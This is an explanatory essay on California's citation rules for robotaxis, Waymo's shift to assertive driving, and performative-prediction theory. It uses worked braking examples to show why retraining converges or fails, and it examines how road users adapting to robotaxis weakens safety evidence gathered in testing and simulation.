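San Bruno police couldn't ticket the Waymo because California recorded moving violations on an individual's driver's license, the DMV explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). In 2024 the legislature passed a law creating an alternative, the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which police issue to the company. The Assembly's paper gives 1 January 2026 as the start date, but the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*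 (2026) gives 1 July.

An officer who sees a violation can tell the car's remote operator to expect a notice and leave the notice with the registration papers in the car. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car might injure someone. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

The rules set no fine for these notices, though news reports call them tickets. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the system depends partly on companies reporting their own violations. The notices matter mainly as evidence the DMV can use when it takes other action against a company. Before the new rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had acted against just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. Now it can also reduce a fleet, limit the roads or hours, or require a human driver. Kelety reports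 that the freeway ban, one such restriction, covers driverless testing as well as paid rides, but Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

Fines alone might do little to deter operators. Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco averaged about $115, so 145 tickets a week cost it roughly $16,700. Even if the city accounted for only half of Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California, the tickets cost less than 10 cents a ride. Restricting where the fleet can drive costs the company far more.

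The new rules also require companies to report when a robotaxi gets stuck in a traffic lane. Until now, the DMV knew about such incidents, including the conings of 2023, only from social media and the news. But companies have to report a stop only if someone must retrieve the car or drive it away, so a car that drives off after a passerby removes the cone wouldn't count. Companies must also report hard braking, which could help explain rear-end crashes, but only for vehicles with a testing permit.

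California wasn't the first state to act. Jacobs's *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* mentions existing rules in other states, including Arizona. California's proposed Senate Bill 1246 would also limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor. Its sponsor, Dave Cortese, doubts that the DMV's rules will change much in the short term, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. During the December 2025 blackout, a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, so the company may struggle to meet the new 30-second response limit in another blackout.

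### Charging people who interfere

Ordinary criminal law works best when someone has destroyed a car. After people burned automated cars in Los Angeles, federal arson investigators joined the search for the culprits. But when people threw eggs at automated cars in Denver, prosecutors initially saw no crime because they had found no damage.

Some California offenses don't require damage. The Vehicle Code forbids tampering with someone else's vehicle and climbing onto one with malicious intent, and the Penal Code forbids willfully and maliciously obstructing a person's free movement in a street. These offenses apply more readily than vandalism to putting a cone on a robotaxi's hood. An obstruction charge is more straightforward if the robotaxi has a rider, because prosecutors would otherwise have to show that the cone obstructed people stuck behind it.

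Making it a specific offense to disable a driverless car would close this gap, but the law would have to exempt pedestrians who have the right of way and firefighters who put out cones. It would also need to distinguish people who deliberately hold a car in place from those who cross slowly.

There is little public evidence on whether prosecutions deter anyone, because news coverage usually ends with an arrest or a charge. La Opinión's *Hombre vandaliza taxi autónomo de Waymo en Los Ángeles*, for example, reports that police detained the East Hollywood suspect but gives no outcome. Cameras should work best against people who attack repeatedly. If police have a 5 percent chance of identifying the culprit after each attack, they have a 79 percent chance of identifying someone who attacks 30 times.

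### From cautious cars to assertive ones

Waymo's change of driving style is the closest example of a complete feedback loop, in which the cars changed how the public behaved and Waymo then changed the cars in response. Some steps in this loop are better documented than others.

| Link | Dates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious cars frustrated riders and other drivers | Before the 2025 change | Documented in complaints and riders' accounts |
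| Drivers learned to go first | Before the 2025 change | Inferred from anecdotes and smaller gaps |
| Disruption led Waymo to change its software | 2025 | Documented in the company's explanation |
| Exploitation led Waymo to change its software | 2025 | Inferred |
| The new style changed how some people reacted | From 2025 | Documented for a few individuals |
| Road users in general give the cars more room | From 2025 | Unknown, because nobody has published measurements |

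electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) describes the early complaints, which were about cars that waited for minutes behind badly parked vehicles or hesitated too long when merging. Neither problem requires anyone to exploit the car. Waymo might have made the same change if every other driver had been perfectly polite, so the loop is documented for frustration but only inferred for exploitation.

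The change also seems to have affected drivers more than pedestrians. SFist reported in 2026 that Waymo's cars remained very cautious near crosswalks and that people still took advantage of this to block or taunt them.

California passed its citation law in 2024 in response to earlier problems with driverless cars. In January 2023, San Francisco officials had complained to the state that the cars were blocking traffic, sometimes for hours. The rules took effect three and a half years after that complaint, and by then some of the cars that had driven too cautiously were making illegal U-turns.

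### Norms during the change

Drivers are already expected to take turns at a four-way stop, so even a visitor to the city would expect a Waymo that arrives first to go first. Earlier Waymos always gave way, which made them predictable only to people who knew this, and those people now have to change what they expect.

The learning example from earlier gives an idea of how long this takes. Suppose a pedestrian remembers the same ten encounters with human drivers, followed by 200 robotaxis that all yielded. New software then yields only 80 percent of the time. After m more encounters, the pedestrian's expectation is on average

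(207 + 0.8 × m) / (210 + m).

An experienced pedestrian's expectation that the car will yield takes 50 encounters to fall to 95 percent, including about ten in which the car doesn't yield. Someone who had seen the cars yield only 60 times would drop below 95 percent after about four failures to yield. The people with the most experience of cautious robotaxis are therefore the slowest to adjust. At one encounter a day, the experienced pedestrian needs seven weeks, and another software update could arrive before then. Whether the cycle of updates and reactions eventually settles down is a mathematical question.

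Real people may adjust faster after a fright, as participants in Leeds did when the light misled them. Many may never have relied on the cars to yield. In a University of California, Berkeley survey cited in the California State Assembly paper, only 51 percent of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco trusted automated vehicles. An operator could also announce a change in driving style before releasing it, so that people don't find out about it in the road the way Schreiber did.

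Assertive driving by automated vehicles probably helps most where road users already share a rule about who goes first. For example, a car that takes its turn at a stop sign reinforces that rule. Accelerating as soon as a pedestrian has cleared the bumper saves perhaps a second and startles the pedestrian, who may no longer be looking at the car.

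## A mathematical model of environments that react

If a company keeps updating its cars to suit the traffic, and the traffic keeps adjusting to the cars, the two may or may not reach a stable state. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine-learning researchers a general way to study such loops by dropping the standard assumption that a model's behavior doesn't affect the distribution its data come from.

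The notation uses θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once the model is deployed. For example, if a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's data therefore depend on its predictions.

A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly a model with settings θ does on a single case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

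PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ).

The performative optimum is the θ with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable point is a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data would give the same model. Repeated retraining means deploying a model, fitting the next model to the data that follow, deploying that one, and so on.

### A car that learns to brake more

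Suppose that a car plans an amount θ of routine braking, the gentle slowing that makes room for others. Other road users demand an amount z by pulling in or stepping out. In traffic with only human drivers, z averages 1. Once people know the car, they push in more the more readily it brakes, and the average becomes 1 + 0.5θ. The loss is

½(z − θ)² + ½θ².

The (z − θ)² term penalizes a mismatch between the braking the car plans and the braking other road users demand. The θ² term penalizes braking itself, which delays passengers. All the numbers are invented.

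If z averages m, the best-fitting θ is m/2. Engineers who fit the car to human traffic therefore choose θ = 0.5. When they deploy the car, average demand rises to 1.25, so retraining gives 0.625. A second retraining gives 0.656, and further retraining converges to 0.667. The losses below leave out a constant that comes from random variation in z.

| Version | Planned braking | Average demand after deployment | Loss the engineers expected | Loss on the street |
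|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to human traffic | 0.500 | 1.250 | 0.250 | 0.406 |
| First retraining | 0.625 | 1.313 | 0.391 | 0.432 |
| Second retraining | 0.656 | 1.328 | 0.431 | 0.441 |
| Stable point | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Performative optimum | 0.400 | 1.200 | – | 0.400 |

The engineers expect each retraining to lower the loss, but it raises it. When they move from 0.5 to 0.625, for example, they expect the loss to fall from 0.406 to 0.391, but it rises to 0.432. The version they fitted to human traffic, before anyone had reacted, has a lower loss than all the retrained ones.

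Retraining misses the optimum because it treats the demand in the data as fixed. The slope of the true risk is

(2θ − m) + 0.5 × (m − θ).

Retraining sets only the (2θ − m) part to zero. The rest is the effect of the car's braking on other people, which equals 0.33 at the stable point, so planning slightly less braking would lower the risk. If planned braking is reduced from its stable value of 0.667 to 0.567, the loss on recorded data rises from 0.444 to 0.454, but the loss on the street falls to 0.417 because people push in less.

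The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model. Accurate predictions don't solve this problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be well calibrated to the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible performative risk. For example, a robotaxi's driving could lead people in a city to push in front of it, and the robotaxi could then predict very accurately how often they will do so.

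The example does not cover emergency braking. An optimum of 0.4 means that the car should make room a little less readily in ordinary negotiations, not that it should brake less for a child in the road. Under the squared loss, hitting someone would count as just a large mismatch, which no operator should accept.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if people's reactions are weak enough compared with the shape of the loss. Their theorem uses three quantities:

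- ε, the sensitivity: if two models' settings differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. The difference between two sets of data is the average distance you would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other.
- β, the smoothness: if a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β.
- γ, the strong convexity: the loss curves upward around its minimum at a rate of at least γ, like a bowl with no flat bottom.

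If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature γ, this moves the lowest point by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and repeated retraining brings them all to the same point.

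In the braking example, ε is 0.5, β is 1 and γ is 2, so the ratio is 0.25. The distances from the stable point are 0.167, 0.042 and 0.010, each a quarter of the one before. This calculation uses the version of the theorem in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, which requires smoothness only in the data. The original definition of β also covers changes in θ. Under that definition, β would be 2, and the theorem would guarantee only that the distance halves each time.

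If people reacted five times as strongly, so that average demand was 1 + 2.5θ, ε would exceed γ/β. Successive rounds of retraining would then set the planned braking to 0.5, 1.125, 1.906 and 2.883, and it would keep growing. The company can't set ε, but it can raise γ by choosing a loss that penalizes braking more heavily, and retraining would then converge despite stronger reactions.

Retraining can also fail to converge when the loss doesn't meet the conditions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear in θ, so γ is 0, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly people react.

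Convergence does not guarantee that the stable point is a good one, but another of their theorems limits how far it can be from an optimum. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum. In the braking example, if planned and demanded braking never differ by more than 2, then L is 2 and the theorem gives a maximum distance of 1. The actual distance is 0.27. If people react weakly, the stable point is therefore nearly optimal, and the operator loses little by ignoring the reaction.

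### Jumps in behavior

Small changes in driving style can cause large changes in how other road users behave. In the crosswalk game, a pedestrian waits when 94 percent confident that the car will yield, but crosses when 96 percent confident. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak, smooth reactions "patently false in practice", because people often act on thresholds.

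A threshold can create two stable points. In a modified braking example, average demand is 1 while θ is below 0.75 and 2 once θ reaches 0.75, because everybody then knows that the car gives way. A car that starts at θ = 0.5 stays there, with a loss of 0.25. A car that starts at 0.8 faces a demand of 2, retrains to 1 and stays there, with a loss of 1. To reach the lower-loss point, the company would have to cut planned braking by more than a quarter in one step, but the data it collects at θ = 1 would not show any benefit from doing so.

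A threshold can also leave no stable point. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise. Retraining therefore makes the model alternate between predicting 0 and 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that such discontinuities are common wherever decision-makers act on a threshold.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by deploying a random mixture of models. Suppose the predictor in that example outputs 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half. The outcomes are then half 0s and half 1s, and no single prediction does noticeably better than the mixture on the pooled data. They show that a stable mixture exists however people react, and that if the loss is convex, an algorithm can find one in roughly d × log(1/e) deployments, where d is the number of settings and e is the error the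 company will tolerate.

For 10 settings and an error of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants. Earlier methods needed a number of deployments that grows like 1/e², or about a million in this case. Farina and Perdomo count deployments because a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year. At that pace, even 70 deployments would take a robotaxi company years, and its driving software has far more than 10 settings.

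Mixtures also assume that people react to whichever model the company has drawn. If each version runs on half of the fleet and all the cars look alike, pedestrians react to the fleet's average behavior instead. The company could switch the whole fleet between versions every week, but people would still remember the previous week's version.

### People who take time to react

The original theory assumes that a model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. In one example, a fraction δ of the data reflects the current model in each round, and the rest carries over from the round before.

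Suppose δ is 0.2 in the braking example. After the company deploys its first version, average demand rises only from 1 to 1.05, although it would reach 1.25 if people had time to adjust. A company that checked after one round would see a fifth of the reaction and might conclude that drivers hardly care how its cars brake. Retraining still converges to 0.667, but it takes 15 rounds instead of two to close 90 percent of the gap.

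Other kinds of memory can stop retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues describe a case in which people respond to the last round's behavior as strongly as to the new model. Retraining then converges only if ε is below ½, compared with 1 without memory. With ε at 0.6, each change in the model is 20 percent larger than the last. In general, they require ε × (1 + β/γ) to be below 1, which is stricter than the original condition.

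The model also covers groups that learn at different speeds, which might include commuters who pass robotaxis every day and occasional visitors. A company can then either retrain every round or leave its software unchanged until the slowest group has adapted. Waiting requires fewer retrainings but usually takes longer. It also helps engineers see more clearly how people react to one version, which matters more on a street than saving computing power.

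### Several companies on the same streets

A pedestrian who can't tell one company's cars from another's reacts to all of them together. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies several learners whose data depend on one another's decisions. One example is competing navigation apps, which all forecast travel times that their combined advice then changes. Retraining by all the companies at once converges to a stable equilibrium under conditions much like those for a single learner.

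Suppose two robotaxi companies of equal size share the streets in the braking example, so that average demand is 1 + 0.25θ₁ + 0.25θ₂. If both retrain without considering how people react, they again end up at 0.667. If each considers its own effect on people but not its effect on its rival, each chooses 0.545 and has a loss of 0.413. If they coordinate, each chooses 0.4 and has a loss of 0.400.

A company that teaches people not to push in gets only half the benefit, because people also push in less on its rival's cars. With ten companies, each would choose 0.644, just below the stable point. A city with many operators might therefore end up with more pushing in than a city with one, unless a regulator or an industry standard coordinated their driving styles.

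### Driving as a sequence of decisions

The braking example treats each encounter as separate, but in real traffic, giving way changes the situation a car faces a second later. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy for acting over many steps, fits this better. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let the deployed policy change both the rewards and the way one situation leads to the next. They show that retraining converges to a stable policy if the objective includes an extra term that discourages abrupt changes and the environment reacts smoothly enough. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends this kind of result to environments that adjust over several rounds.

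Random mixtures help less here. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is locally stable if no small change to the policy would help, judged by the situations the current policy leads to. It is globally stable if no other policy would do better in the same surroundings. Mandal proves that software can always reach local stability, but constructs a case in which every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount. In that case, the software has to get through a chain of situations before it receives any reward.

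Merging onto a busy road has a similar structure. A car that waits at every opening collects little data about what happens after it commits to one. Small adjustments may then look useless even if a consistently more assertive policy would work.

Most of this research looks for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier work for settling for them and looks for the optimal policy instead. To find it, an operator needs to know how people would respond to policies it has not yet deployed.

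### Separating the reaction from ordinary drift

In the braking example, the company could find the optimum after only two deployments. With planned braking at 0.5, it sees an average demand of 1.25, and at 0.625 it sees 1.3125. Demand rose by half as much as planned braking, so the reaction is 0.5, and the engineers can calculate that planned braking of 0.4 is best.

Suppose that roadworks raise demand by another 0.0625 between the two deployments. The engineers attribute the whole increase to their own car and estimate the reaction at 1 instead of 0.5. From this estimate, they calculate that they should plan no routine braking. An outside change of only about 5 percent in demand doubled the estimate because the two versions were so similar.

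Lee and Zrnic (2026) model this mixture of causes in *Partially Performative Prediction*. In their framework, a share α of the data comes from outside changes, such as roadworks or the seasons, and the rest comes from people's reactions to the model. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − α) × εβ/γ. If α is 0.5, the ratio in the braking example falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

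A larger share of ordinary drift thus weakens the loop but also moves the point the company is trying to reach. Lee and Zrnic find that retraining on the latest data works well when outside conditions change slowly and poorly when they change unpredictably. To learn how people react, a company would do better to run two versions at the same time in similar cities, so that ordinary drift affects both.

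### Older ideas about the same problem

Economists worried about such loops long before computer scientists did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner begin with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy it describes. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that at least one published forecast will still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

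In a 1976 paper, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship observed under one policy can't reliably predict the effects of another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. By this argument, known as the Lucas critique, the gaps that drivers accepted before robotaxis arrived can't reliably predict the gaps they will accept afterward. The model represents this change in behavior by making D(θ) depend on θ.

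Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. For example, if a regulator judged robotaxis by how rarely they brake hard, a company could improve its score with cars that brake gently but too late. Performative prediction is broader because D(θ) also covers reactions by people who have no interest in the company's targets and may not know they are reacting.

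Strategic classification is the most closely related field within computer science, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces it to work from 2011 and 2016. It studies people who deliberately change how they appear to a model to get a better decision, such as loan applicants who open or close credit lines. Perdomo and colleagues show that it is a special case of their theory in which the performative optimum is the leader's best strategy in a Stackelberg game. Strategic classification covers a driver who cuts in because the car will brake but not one who has drifted into following more closely, although both contribute to the same D(θ).

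### Evidence from other AI systems

Researchers have measured such feedback in online search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an experiment that changed the order of search results at random. Because the order is random, a page's quality cannot explain why more people choose it if they do so when it is ranked higher.

Medical researchers have also measured how acting on a prediction changes outcomes. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a cut-off, outcomes jump at the cut-off. Patients just above and just below it are nearly alike, so the jump shows the effect of acting on the prediction. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2021 study by Chyn, Gold and Hastings as an empirical example. Researchers could look for similar jumps in how people behave around robotaxis on the day a company changes its software.

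The evidence on lending is weaker because it comes from simulations. Brown and colleagues used real credit records of 18,357 people and assumed a rule for how applicants would respond to a bank's model. They made three copies of this population, which reacted at different speeds. When the bank retrained its model every round, the fastest group received 2.37 percent more favorable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. The result therefore shows what could happen if applicants followed the assumed rule.

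Navigation apps are the nearest comparison to robotaxis, since a forecast of light traffic on a route attracts drivers who then fill it. This effect partly corrects itself, because drivers avoid the route once it is busy. With robotaxis, braking reinforces itself, because the more a car brakes, the more people make it brake.

### Where robotaxis fit the model badly

Hostile people are hard to describe with D(θ). The man suspected of egging Waymo's cars in Denver seems to object to the cars being there at all, so a change in how they brake would probably make no difference to him. In the braking example, he would raise the constant 1 and leave the reaction 0.5 unchanged. The theory also assumes that the public follows a fixed rule, even if nobody knows it, but people who want to stop the cars may change that rule by looking for whatever works against the latest version.

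Norms can shift suddenly for reasons unrelated to the software. People across a whole city could learn from a viral video in a day that a cone stops the car. The same software would then produce different data from one day to the next, which the original theory rules out. Models with memory allow for gradual learning, but they also assume that people react according to a fixed rule.

Nobody knows the response function for real streets, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed one exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They suggest reading their guarantees as conditional on people's reactions being mild. For robotaxis, studies conflict even on whether drivers follow automated cars more closely or less, so we can't yet say whether ε is below γ/β. The answer could also differ between drivers and pedestrians, or between Phoenix and San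 Francisco.

A company could learn more by experimenting, but only some experiments are acceptable. To compare planned braking of 0.5 and 0.625, it would need to detect a difference of 0.0625 in average demand. If demand has a standard deviation of 1, an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference requires about 4,000 encounters with each version, and nobody needs to be hurt. To have the same chance of detecting that one version injures 10 percent more people than the other, the company would have to wait for about 1,650 injuries with the safer version and 1,800 with the other.

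An operator can therefore measure how people react to small differences in routine driving, where a mistake causes a delay of seconds. It can't ethically make cars less willing to stop for pedestrians to measure how many still step out. For those encounters, it has to rely on simulation, near misses and whatever it can learn from its existing software.

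## What adaptation does to safety evidence gathered before deployment

Before a company takes the drivers out of its cars, it has to argue that the cars will be safe without them. It bases the argument on test drives, simulations and sometimes mathematical proofs, and each of these assumes something about how other people will behave. The claim therefore has a condition attached:

if the environment satisfies A, the system guarantees G.

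Tests before deployment might show that a car has fewer than one injury crash per million miles, assuming that no more than half of the drivers who cut in leave a gap of less than 10 m. If drivers learn that robotaxis brake for them and start cutting in closer, that assumption becomes false although nobody has changed the software. The crash rate may still be below the limit, because the engineers may have left a margin, but the old tests no longer show that it is.

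A company knows when it has changed its software and can test the new version, but it can easily miss a change in how road users behave, because nothing marks when it happens.

### A safe distance and a typical cut-in

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules with explicit assumptions about other people. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They formalized common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, and proved that cars wouldn't collide if everyone followed them.

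Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes these rules as contracts: each car must behave responsibly and may rely on the others to do the same. Without such assumptions, no proof of safety is possible on a busy road, because a car surrounded by highway traffic cannot avoid a collision if the cars around it close in.

The best-known part of RSS is the distance that a car must keep from the one ahead:

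d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_own) − v_f² / (2 × b_lead).

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the time the car behind takes to respond. The car behind might still be accelerating at rate a during that time, and then it brakes at b_own or harder. The car ahead brakes at b_lead at most. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the braking distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

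We can apply this to the cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars. The merging car's median speed was 51.7 km/h, and the median speed difference was 6.9 km/h, which puts the Waymo at about 44.8 km/h. This is only an approximation, because subtracting one median from another doesn't give the median speed of the Waymo cars. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s², the safe distance is

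6.2 + 0.3 + 22.6 − 12.9 = 16.2 m.

The median gap in those cut-ins was 7.58 m, less than half of that.

The result depends heavily on these parameters, which are illustrative. Hasuo cites an example with a response time of 0.3 seconds and the other values unchanged, which would reduce the safe distance to 12.2 m. If the Waymo could reliably brake at 6.5 m/s² instead of 4, the median gap would be just about enough. The calculation shows how a company could prove that its car is safe at 16 m and then put it on streets where drivers typically leave it 8 m. It doesn't show that Waymo's cars were in danger, since Waymo may use other rules and values.

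With the same parameters, the median cut-in ahead of a human-driven car requires a gap of about 11.7 m, but drivers left 9.57 m. The assumption that people don't cut in too closely was therefore already false in ordinary traffic. Adaptation can make it false more often or by a wider margin.

### After the cut-in

In RSS, a situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. A car in the next lane may already be too close lengthwise, so the danger begins when it moves over. Its driver must then stop moving sideways, and the robotaxi must not move toward the car.

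If the driver merges anyway, the robotaxi must brake or steer away to avoid a collision, if it can do so without causing another one. It also has to plan a return to a safe distance. In the example, the robotaxi may have to do very little, because the merging car pulls away at 1.9 m per second. If both cars hold their speeds, the gap grows from 7.58 m to 16.2 m in about four and a half seconds.

Alhuraish and colleagues found that Waymo's cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers. The researchers describe the Waymo cars' slowing as active deceleration to restore a safety margin, but it averages only about 0.3 m/s², which a driver could achieve by easing off the accelerator.

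If the cars collide, RSS assigns responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly, in this case the driver who kept merging. The robotaxi shares responsibility only if it also failed to respond properly. RSS therefore guarantees that the car won't cause a collision, but the car can still be in one. This guarantee matters in a lawsuit, but if drivers adapt by cutting in more recklessly, collisions and passenger injuries can increase without violating it.

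The company can't solve this just by choosing more cautious parameters. If it assumed that the car ahead could stop instantly, the robotaxi would have to treat every moving car as if it were standing still, and traffic couldn't flow. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors want regulators to set reasonable values. But values that are reasonable for human traffic may not stay reasonable once people have adapted, so regulators would have to revisit them.

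Driving cautiously to allow for other drivers' behavior can also change that behavior. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 m more room on highways, but they acknowledge that the Waymo's long following distance may create the space that drivers cut into. If so, an extra 2 m could attract more cut-ins.

### Replaying recorded traffic

Test drives alone can't provide enough evidence of safety before launch. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues estimate that it would take at least 30 million miles to show that a car matches the human rate of about one fatal crash per million hours, and 30 billion miles to show a rate a thousand times lower. Even the shorter test is weak, because a car that has exactly one fatal crash per million hours has a 37 percent chance of completing a million hours without any. At Waymo's current pace of about 4 million miles a week, the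 shorter test would take less than eight weeks, but the longer one would take 144 years, during which the public would change its behavior many times.

Companies can cover many more miles in simulation. The simplest kind is log replay, in which recorded road users repeat what they did, whatever the simulated car does. If the simulated car brakes where the recorded one did not, the driver behind can run into it, even when a real person would have avoided the collision. If it leaves a longer gap, no driver responds by cutting in, so log replay can miss cut-ins that a cautious robotaxi would provoke.

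Researchers still use log replay for practical reasons. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a driving program among road users who follow their recorded paths, and rewards it partly by comparing its path with the recorded car's. If other cars reacted to the program, the recorded path might no longer be a good one to follow, so the comparison could be misleading.

The recordings are another weakness. Zhang and colleagues compared Waymo's public clips with robotaxis filmed in Phoenix and warned that models fitted only to the clips may understate how risky and varied real driving is. Waymo also cut its recordings into segments of 20 seconds or less, which are too short to show how a driver's behavior changes over several traffic lights, let alone over a year.

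Traffic simulators that do let cars respond have a similar limitation. Alhuraish and colleagues say that three widely used ones (SUMO, VISSIM and AIMSUN) take their gap settings from studies of human drivers among other human drivers. The researchers conclude that these simulators underestimate how often drivers cut in on automated cars and how closely. Their data support the claim about closeness better than the claim about frequency.

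### Simulated road users that react

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reactive simulation improves on log replay, in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The researchers took 2,636 recorded traffic scenes and gave the automated car a new path in each, for example by making it stop, change lanes or turn elsewhere. Under log replay, at least one other vehicle hit the car in 83 percent of the scenes. The researchers had chosen paths that would cause conflicts, so this is not a typical failure rate and shows only that log replay is useless for such scenes.

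Software trained on recorded driving then controlled the other vehicles. Per 100 scenes, log replay produced an average of 98 collisions in which the other vehicle was at fault. The best software produced 14, and the worst 62.

Even the best programs had trouble with a car they didn't control. When the same program steered every vehicle, including the automated car, there was only about one collision with that car per 100 scenes. The programs had learned to reproduce recorded traffic, and they did much worse when the car did something that wasn't in the recording. More realistic programs did not always react better. One program stayed closer to the recorded paths than another but caused more than four times as many collisions with the rerouted car.

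Reactive traffic doesn't always give better results than replayed traffic, either. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that early in a simulated drive, fully reactive traffic gave results more than 23 percent better than replay, as measured by collisions. An even mix of reactive and replayed road users did best overall, possibly because the replayed vehicles kept the scene from drifting too far from real traffic.

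A simulated driver may react to a robotaxi within seconds, braking when it brakes, yet treat it exactly like any other car. That doesn't show how drivers adapt to robotaxis over months. *ReactSim-Bench* checks whether simulated drivers avoid collisions, stay on the road and obey the laws of physics, but not whether they behave like people who know from a hundred encounters that robotaxis yield.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors point out that a simulator that is accurate for one version of the driving software may be inaccurate for another, because the new version may do something that confuses human drivers. The simulator can also become inaccurate for the same version once people adapt to the way the software drives.

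A company could partly correct for this by training simulated drivers on recordings from cities where robotaxis have operated for years. Recordings from San Francisco might predict how people will drive in Denver in 2029 better than recordings made in Denver today. The company could also test how wrong its assumptions can be before the car becomes unsafe, for example by shrinking every accepted gap by 10, 20 and then 30 percent. This test doesn't require the company to predict how people will adapt, but it covers only the kinds of change that an engineer thinks to try.

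### Reweighting old test results

If people change only how often they do certain things, a company may not need to repeat its tests. It can recalculate the old results using the new frequencies.

Suppose that a cut-in under 10 m carries three times the risk of a longer one. In front of human-driven cars, 51.8 percent of cut-ins were that short. If a longer cut-in has a risk of 1, the average risk is

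0.518 × 3 + 0.482 × 1 = 2.04.

In front of Waymo's cars, the share was 68.0 percent, which gives

0.680 × 3 + 0.320 × 1 = 2.36.

The risk per cut-in is about 16 percent higher. A company that had tested its car among drivers of the first kind could get the same answer by weighting the short cut-ins in its results by 1.31 (0.680/0.518) and the longer ones by 0.66 (0.320/0.482).

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use weights of this kind to save time. They simulate dangerous events much more often than they occur in real traffic, then weight each result by how likely the event really is. In principle, they could update the weights as people adapt. However, weights can't account for new behavior that never occurred in the tests, because there is no result to adjust.

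The calculation also assumes that the risk within each group stays the same. Gaps under 5 m were actually rarer in front of Waymo's cars, at 9.1 percent compared with 14.4 percent. Suppose that those carry a risk of 6, gaps of 5 to 10 m a risk of 2, and longer gaps a risk of 1. The averages are then

- ahead of human-driven cars: 0.144 × 6 + 0.374 × 2 + 0.482 × 1 = 2.09
- ahead of Waymo's cars: 0.091 × 6 + 0.589 × 2 + 0.320 × 1 = 2.04.

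The same data now show a slight fall in risk instead of a 16 percent rise. In human traffic, a cut-in under 10 m is still about three times as risky on average as a longer one, but in front of the Waymo it is only about two and a half times as risky, because fewer of the short gaps there are extremely short.

Other changes in driver behavior could make a cut-in at a given distance riskier. A driver who trusts the robotaxi may cut in at 8 m without checking the mirror, or brake immediately afterward. The risk per mile from cut-ins also depends on how often they happen. If the risk per cut-in rises by 16 percent and drivers cut in twice as often, the risk per mile from cut-ins rises by 132 percent.

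### Safety cases and standards

Companies collect their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several standards set out what a safety case should cover, but they treat human responses differently.

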